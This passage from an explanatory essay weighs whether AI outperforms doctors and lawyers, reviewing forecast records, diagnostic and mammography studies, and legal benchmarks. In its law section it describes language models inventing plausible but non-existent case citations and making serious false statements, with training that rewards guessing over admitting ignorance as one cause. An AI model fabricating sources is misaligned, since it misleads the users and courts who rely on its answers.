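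But AGI hasn't arrived, so "twenty years too late" compares Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts, not with an actual arrival date. The same general method has also produced a forecast that was too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

### The forecasts for 2025

A group of AI enthusiasts predicted test scores much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the forecasting website AI Digest, and the research group Epoch AI compared their median answers with the best results at the end of the year.

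| Benchmark | Tasks | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because the OSWorld result was 66.3% at the time of the analysis and was later corrected upwards. Based on the final figures, two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were clearly too low.

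Many respondents also had an advantage. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people in the ranking answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and made 40% easier to predict. Still, they did much better than the LEAP panellists, who had several more months of evidence and mostly expected less than Todd's 32% a year later. The AI Digest group was unusually confident about AI, with half of its members expecting machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and that confidence helped them predict test scores for 2025.

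The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

### The AI Futures Project's changes of date

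The AI Futures Project has publicly changed its dates more often than most forecasters. By January 2026, nine months after it published the *AI 2027* scenario, newspapers were reporting that it had pushed back its forecast. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, for example, said the group now predicted superintelligence for 2034.

Part of that delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median. The scenario used 2027 because the group thought it the most likely year. A median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it can be much later than the most likely year if there is a substantial chance of a long wait. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. When the scenario appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo's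 median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, real delays of about two and a half and three and a half years.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved both medians back toward the present by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They moved them slightly earlier again in August, and in November the group concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027.

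Good forecasters revise their forecasts, but their revisions should be hard to predict, with some going up and some going down. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance but expects next year's evidence to raise that to 60% on average should already be saying 60%. The AI Futures Project meets this standard better than AI Impacts' respondents, whose date for machines that beat people at every task has moved earlier in every new survey. The respondents may have been too slow to react to the evidence, but three revisions in the same direction could also be chance, since three coin tosses come up all heads one time in eight.

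The reasons for the AI Futures Project's changes to its forecasts are more worrying than the changes themselves. Its move to later dates in December 2025 came more from redesigning its model than from developments in AI. Some of the April change came from new data, such as METR's finding that time horizons were doubling faster than before. Some came from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had thought AI would need to manage three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one number in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

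By August the group had added two more ways of estimating that date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found that all three methods gave similar answers, which made them somewhat more confident. But they chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing beliefs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

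The group has also checked *AI 2027* against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. By August 2026 the estimate of the overall speed had risen to between 70% and 90%. This is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, and it gives the group some reason to move its dates earlier again.

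The November change is harder to judge. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with its direction but thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. On the whole, the revisions look like honest updates by people whose evidence can't yet fix a date to within several years. In August, for example, Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would take over all of a leading company's coding sometime between June 2027 and October 2070.

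### How much a short record can support

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania likewise writes that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been proved correct, but that the growth and job losses others predicted have yet to appear. The main economic effect that forecasters underestimated was AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Spending on AI can evidently grow very fast before it shows up in national statistics.

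The claim that machines will outperform professionals falls somewhere between these two kinds of forecast. It is about capability, where recent forecasts have been too cautious, but it covers whole jobs, and Hinton went wrong by treating one task as the whole job. The overly cautious forecasts are a reason to expect machines to reach expert level sooner on tasks that resemble benchmarks, though they are much weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

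The recent record also provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the same few models set the top scores on most benchmarks. One unexpectedly good model can make a whole set of forecasts look too slow at once. Todd's review covers only 18 months, while LEAP's middle date of 2050 is about 24 years away. Chip shortages or new training methods could change the rate of progress several times before then.

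Accurate predictions over one year do not show whose long-range forecast to trust. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 predicted the results for 2025 about as well as people who expected this to happen later.

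## Does AI already diagnose and treat better than doctors?

In most recent comparisons, language models have diagnosed written cases correctly more often than doctors. There is much less evidence on treatment, and very little of it comes from AI treating real patients. Medicine is still a good field in which to start testing the forecast, because researchers can give doctors and machines the same case, and later medical tests usually show what was wrong with the patient.

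### Hard cases and emergency records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the broadest comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. They ran six experiments, most of them on o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They began with 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. Developers have tested diagnostic programs on this series since the 1950s.

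For each case the model wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. The right disease was somewhere on the list in 78% of cases and at the top in 52%. The researchers had doctors' answers for 101 of the cases, and the model did better than the doctors on those. When asked which test to do next, it chose the right one 87.5% of the time.

The journal had published most of these cases before the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model might have memorized some answers. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But judging from those percentages, there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect of memorization.

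The emergency-room experiment avoids this problem, and nobody had tidied up its cases for teaching. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues drew 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency patients whom a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, had admitted to a general ward or intensive care, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The final analysis covers 76 of them. The full version of OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors read the same records at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Software put the lists into one format, and two other doctors scored them without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, the scorers usually said they couldn't tell.

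The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage the model was right about 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. The model's advantage was therefore largest when there was little information, which is also when a good second opinion is most useful.

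Two doctors are a small sample, and both were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The hospital admitted every patient, so the experiment can't show whether the model would recognise who could safely go home. At the later stages, the records included the treating doctors' examination findings and reasoning, which the model could build on. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an outside expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. Its mistakes might be concentrated among elderly people, for example, or those who speak little English.

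Some of the other results sound more impressive than they are. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got full marks for presenting its reasoning 78 times out of 80, while senior doctors did so 28 times out of 80. But the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and a model can write at length without fatigue or time pressure. When the researchers counted how many of the diseases a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list of possible diagnoses, the model was not significantly better than the doctors. They called its performance "superhuman" in the title of the 2024 version but dropped the word from the published one.

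### How Microsoft's system questions, tests and counts the cost

Doctors normally have to decide what to ask and which tests are worth doing, because they don't start with a complete file. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into a benchmark for this part of the work. A doctor or a program gets two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

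A language model with access to the whole case file acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test the patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and judged that none leaked the diagnosis. Another language model then marks the player's final diagnosis out of five. A four or five counts as correct, because it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

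The software also adds up the cost of reaching a diagnosis. Each unbroken run of questions counts as one visit to a doctor and costs $300, and ordering a test ends the visit. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. A player who asks six questions, orders tests costing $100 and $900, then asks two more questions before giving a diagnosis would spend $1,600.

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It is software that makes one language model play five members of a medical panel, and each round goes roughly like this:

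1. One member lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities in light of the latest finding.
2. A second proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases.
3. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
4. A fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
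5. A fifth checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.
6. The panel debates, then asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

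In the 2025 preprint, 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963. MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,396, and its most accurate version reached 85.5% at $7,184. Microsoft had barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and any other online source of medical information, to keep them from finding the published cases. But the rule favored the model, which had been trained on a huge amount of medical writing, while a family doctor who half-remembered a rare disease couldn't look it up.

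Microsoft relaxed this rule for the version that *Science* published in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the generalists could now consult reference materials and got 36.1% of the cases right, while MAI-DxO got 83.2%. The system therefore led by 47 percentage points, down from at least 60 in the preprint. The reference materials may not explain all of the doctors' improvement, since the doctors in the preprint attempted only the 56 most recent cases.

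In the *Science* paper's second test, on 325 records of emergency patients, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. This test is more relevant to ordinary medicine because no journal had selected the patients for being puzzling. The records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database built from patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, so both of the main emergency comparisons use data from a single Boston teaching hospital.

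Most of the lead over doctors came from the language model rather than the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases, 43 points above the doctors. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. It helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score on the hard cases from 72% to nearly 87%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

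The doctors also worked alone, and none was a specialist. The result shows that AI beats individual generalists by a wide margin, even the best of the 21 doctors in the preprint, who scored 41%. It doesn't show that AI beats the care these patients would actually get, because a hospital would normally pass such a case to a specialist or discuss it in a team. Nori and colleagues point out another limit, that none of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone with a headache would do a lot of harm in a clinic, but this benchmark couldn't detect the problem.

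### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is the opposite situation, since nearly all the women are healthy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI program first sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

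Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity), so about 15 in every 1,000 of them had a false alarm.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so one can work backwards to the numbers found at screening:

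- with AI: 1.55 × 0.805 / 0.195 ≈ 6.4 per 1,000 women
- without AI: 1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262 ≈ 5.0 per 1,000 women

The AI group thus had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. We can't yet tell from the figures how many were of each kind. The fall in interval cancers was also small enough to be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse than standard reading, and it did.

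AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to interim results cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

This trial should count for more than a set of case puzzles, even though its margins are much smaller. The researchers randomly assigned how each woman's scan would be read, so the two groups should have had about the same amount of cancer to find. They then followed the women long enough to learn about cancers that everyone had missed. In a published case, doctors have already established that the patient has a diagnosable disease and have picked out the facts worth writing down. A model's success on such cases doesn't show how it would handle the many patients who have little wrong with them.

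But good trials are slow. The Swedish women joined in 2021 and 2022, so the program the trial tested was several years old by the time the full results came out. The trial also compared AI plus radiologists with radiologists alone, so it doesn't show what would happen without a radiologist, even for reading scans, the task behind Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

### When doctors or patients use the AI

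Doctors using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not outscore the model alone in two experiments that Brodeur and colleagues used as a baseline. In one, 50 generalists worked through six unpublished diagnostic cases, with half of the doctors using GPT-4 and half using only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. In the other, 92 doctors planned the next steps in treating five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 41% and those without it 34%, while GPT-4 by itself scored 42%.

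Xing suggests that the doctors in the treatment experiment may have deferred to the model, because their score was almost the same as the model's. That's possible, but similar scores don't prove that the doctors copied its answers. The diagnostic experiment is also evidence against this, because the doctors there seem to have ignored or overruled a lot of good advice. They would have scored around 92% if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers.

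When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same treatment cases, it scored 89%, about 42 points more than the doctors with GPT-4 after adjusting for differences between the cases. It scored 97% on the diagnostic cases, but there were only six, so its lead over the doctors could have been due to chance. Neither comparison was randomised, because the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. Still, the rise from 42% for GPT-4 to 89% for o1-preview is very large for models released about 18 months apart. Although it rests on only five written cases, it is the best evidence so far that AI can plan treatment as well as diagnose.

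Language models do much worse when members of the public have to describe the problem. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios. People using the same models named one in under 35%, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the reply.

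The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might be better at drawing out details the user has omitted, as MAI-DxO did with the hand sanitiser. But MAI-DxO's gatekeeper answers precise questions in clinical language, which a frightened person with chest pain may not do. Inc. Russia reports that Google has begun testing its medical system AMIE with real patients during urgent-care visits, with doctors watching the conversations live.

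### Prescribing in Utah

Some American patients can already get a prescription from an AI system. Utah first allowed one company's system to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewal is a fairly safe place to start, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In October 2026 the state let a system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a doctor must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions in advance. A doctor reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

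If a system makes a serious mistake in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake would be good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%, and 500 that it is below about 0.6%. That may be reassuring enough for acne creams, but a 0.6% rate would be alarming for a blood thinner, and the state would need a much longer period of supervision to show that the rate was low enough.

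The pilots also don't test whether the AI prescribes better than doctors. A regulator can reasonably accept a system slightly worse than a dermatologist if many patients would otherwise wait several months. Utah's decision is therefore evidence of adoption, but only weak evidence that AI outperforms doctors.

### What AI has surpassed, and what nobody has tested

AI is now better than individual generalist doctors at working out, from written information, which diseases a seriously ill adult might have. Two research teams found this using different models and scoring methods, and better models are now available. In breast screening, radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it, but it isn't yet certain how much the women benefit. The evidence on treatment is promising but comes from very few examples. Nobody has done a study of similar quality comparing AI with the specialists or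 hospital teams who would take over the hardest cases.

These experiments hardly test physical examination. A record may say that a patient's abdomen is rigid, but only because someone pressed on it and recognised what they felt. Brodeur and colleagues also note that doctors use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is, and that existing studies suggest models are weaker with such information than with text. A nurse could examine the patient and type in the findings, which might work well, but that isn't the service the experiments tested.

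Consent is harder to score because there may be no right answer. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently, one accepting harsh treatment for a chance of a few more years and the other refusing it. A fair test would need to check whether patients understood their options and whether they still agreed with their choice months later. Hardly any studies have compared AI with doctors on long-term care either. The doctors in Microsoft's preprint spent about 12 minutes on each case, while someone with diabetes may need decades of adjustments to their care, including during months when they stop taking their tablets.

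A randomised trial could answer much of this question. Clinics would assign ordinary patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong, to a doctor alone, a doctor using AI, or an AI system with a nurse who examines them and a doctor who steps in only for safety. Researchers would count missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests, complications and deaths over at least a year, and much longer for chronic illness. If 5% of patients normally suffer harm from a wrong diagnosis and AI cut that to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group, or roughly 20,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

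Inc. Russia reports that in Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess who agree to take part will get their usual care while MAI-DxO makes its own recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. The study will show how well the system performs on patients whose cases nobody has written up in advance. Because the doctors will still make the decisions, it can't show whether patients would be healthier if the system made them.

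## Can AI analyse law better than lawyers?

AI tools now beat practising lawyers at answering short legal research questions and roughly match them at drafting routine contracts. On long assignments, even the best systems usually leave out something important, but nobody has published how often lawyers do the same when marked as strictly. Legal answers are also harder to score than medical diagnoses, because there is often no later test that shows which answer was right.

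Early claims about AI and law relied on exams. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. The researcher Eric Martínez objected that this percentile compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. Later studies have tested AI on tasks that lawyers do in practice.

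### Research

The best comparison with lawyers is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with reference answers. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, answered the questions. Lawyers from an American firm also answered them, with two weeks to do so and access to any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the mark, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

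In a study of legal research, the AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025). Part of the gap may come from style, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers that sometimes left out points the law firms wanted. The lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products and did better on four of the ten types of question. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, so the study may have left out some weak ones. Mondaq's *Human vs machine vs legal machine* points out that most of the questions seemed to have a single, direct answer.

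*Legal Research Bench* is a harder test. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 open-ended questions, each with about nine points that a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it includes every point and all its citations are correct. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks. By 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard with 55.8%.

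No lawyers' scores are available for comparison, and a pass rate of 55.8% isn't necessarily worse than theirs. If a lawyer had a 95% chance of getting each of nine points right, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all nine would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Testing lawyers would be affordable, since one lawyer spending two hours on each question could answer all 208 in the test set in about ten working weeks.

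The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. They passed these questions 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Lawyers would also expect such questions to be difficult.

### Document review and long assignments

Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, compared AI tools with lawyers on several kinds of document work, using more than 500 samples. The lawyers thought they were doing ordinary client work, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025). Software did most of the grading. One AI tool, Oliver, beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers came first at redlining (marking changes to a contract) and at research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings, according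 to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The tools tested are now nearly two years old, so the lawyers may have since lost these leads.

Newer tests give an agent a whole assignment. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark that the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to produce. One task is to read the contracts of a company for sale, find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the deal team.

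Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 unpublished assignments from 24 areas of law. Three AI models mark the answers, and one false statement on a substantive point reduces an assignment's score to zero. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8%, although it met 94.4% of the individual requirements. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the requirements but averaged 1.68 serious false statements per assignment and scored only 8.9%.

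The leaderboard gives no scores for lawyers. A senior lawyer might easily fix a report that lacks one or two points, but would first have to find what is missing, and that could mean rereading most of the contracts.

### Drafting

In September 2025 the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers who had ten years' experience on average. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time and the AI tools 57%, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one contract across the 30 tasks. Graders used automated scoring and expert review to mark 450 drafts. If every tool attempted every task, only about two drafts per task came from lawyers.

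The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. On one task, only a lawyer correctly copied a company's details from a screenshot. But another lawyer typed 9% instead of 10% in a penalty clause, a mistake no AI tool made. The lawyers failed to warn of any of the serious legal risks built into some tasks, while specialised legal tools flagged such risks in 83% of their drafts. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, and the tools took seconds.

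The strongest randomised evidence is about people using AI, not AI working alone. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 law students six tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources. According to the trial's registered design, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on five criteria. The design doesn't specify blind grading.

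LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that quality rose on four of the six tasks, by 10–28% with o1-preview and 8–15% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the contract. Productivity rose by 50–130% on five tasks. The researchers defined productivity as quality divided by the minutes spent, which the students timed themselves. Work that is 20% better and takes 25% less time therefore counts as a 60% gain (1.20/0.75 = 1.6).

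An earlier trial with blind grading, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly. The newer tools therefore seem to have improved quality more, although the two trials set different tasks. In a third trial, with about 100 students, using AI to revise a memo often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*.

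### Prediction, advice and advocacy

Prediction should be the easiest legal skill to score, because courts eventually announce their decisions. In the best-known contest, a statistical model predicted whether the US Supreme Court would uphold or overturn lower-court decisions in its 2002 term. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 59% for legal experts. The model used six facts about each case, such as which court it came from, and ignored the legal arguments. It clearly beat the experts without reasoning as they do, but the contest covered only one court and one kind of prediction. A fair test of today's language models would need undecided cases, whose outcomes can't be in the training data.

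The closest thing to a test of advice is a study of contract law teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American law professors to answer questions that first-year students might ask. The professors then compared pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. Across 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

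The AI's advantage was about as large on hypothetical cases and policy questions as on questions of recall. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of the lead. This is impressive evidence about short written explanations. It doesn't cover work with clients, who may leave out an embarrassing fact or need to be talked out of a lawsuit they could win but can't afford.

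Evidence on advocacy is much weaker. *LegalWorld* (2026) puts AI lawyers through simulated litigation, and the three models shown scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on courtroom skills, apparently out of 1. The simulation included no human lawyers, so these scores don't show whether an AI would win more cases than a human would. The simulation also didn't test cross-examining a nervous or dishonest witness in person.

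### Why language models invent cases

American case citations follow a rigid pattern of names, numbers and abbreviations. A language model's training data contains vast numbers of these citations, but a particular minor case may appear only once or twice, so the model learns the pattern much better than the individual cases. If a user asks for a decision supporting some argument, the model can produce a convincing name and number that belong to no real case, because predicting the next piece of text doesn't involve looking the case up. Training can make this worse if graders reward correct answers but give nothing for "I don't know", because a guess then never scores less than admitting ignorance.

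Most legal tools now search a database first and give the model the documents they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. In OpenAI's own test on 200 questions from the same benchmark, adding instructions for legal work and a specialised index of American law raised its Astra model's score from 38.7% to 54%, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US*.

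A database check can show that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument. An AI model may misread a real decision, rely on one that a higher court has overruled, or miss the one that matters most. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval still gave false or unsupported information in 17–33% of their answers. Today's tools are probably better, but errors remain. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, 4.3% of the models' answers contained every required point and failed only because a cited link was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

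### What courts have done

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court dealt in June 2023 with decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin records such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal technology company Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, so it grew by about five cases a day in 2026.

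We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. Some of the growth may reflect more careful checking by judges and opposing lawyers. The database also includes people representing themselves.

Judges have mostly punished lawyers for failing to check AI's work, not for using AI. In one New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations, and filed more false ones after the court questioned the first. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The same month, a Brooklyn judge found that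 another lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no penalty, according to the firm's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026).

Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that in June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case for using AI in their arguments. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Lawyers could have avoided most such cases by looking up every citation, so the cases are better evidence of careless use than of what a model can do with a good database and a careful reviewer.

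### What "better" can mean in law

Experts often disagree about what a good legal answer is. On some questions, two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both do excellent work. When three lawyers graded the same answers for *Legal Research Bench*, they agreed on only 83.4% of the required points, even though the questions were meant to have objective answers. An AI grader agreed with the lawyers' majority 87.4% of the time. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, professors who judged the same pair of answers agreed more often than personal taste would explain, but far from always.

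Most benchmarks also supply the facts, while lawyers often have to establish them. One sample question from *Legal Research Bench* concerns a haulage firm that leased two refrigerated trailers, both of which broke down. One of the supplied facts is that the leasing company gave the firm a copy of the purchase contract before the firm signed the lease. That helps bring the lease under a rule requiring the firm to keep paying even though the trailers don't work. In a real dispute, the firm might deny receiving the contract, and the case could depend on finding an old email or persuading a judge to believe a witness.

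A judgment's authority is separate from its quality. A judge's ruling binds the parties because the law gives the judge that power, and even a poorly reasoned ruling binds them until a higher court overturns it. The American judge Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. A machine's opinion would have no legal force even if it were clearer and more consistent than one by any judge on the court. Legislators could give machines the power to decide some disputes, but that wouldn't improve the machines' reasoning.

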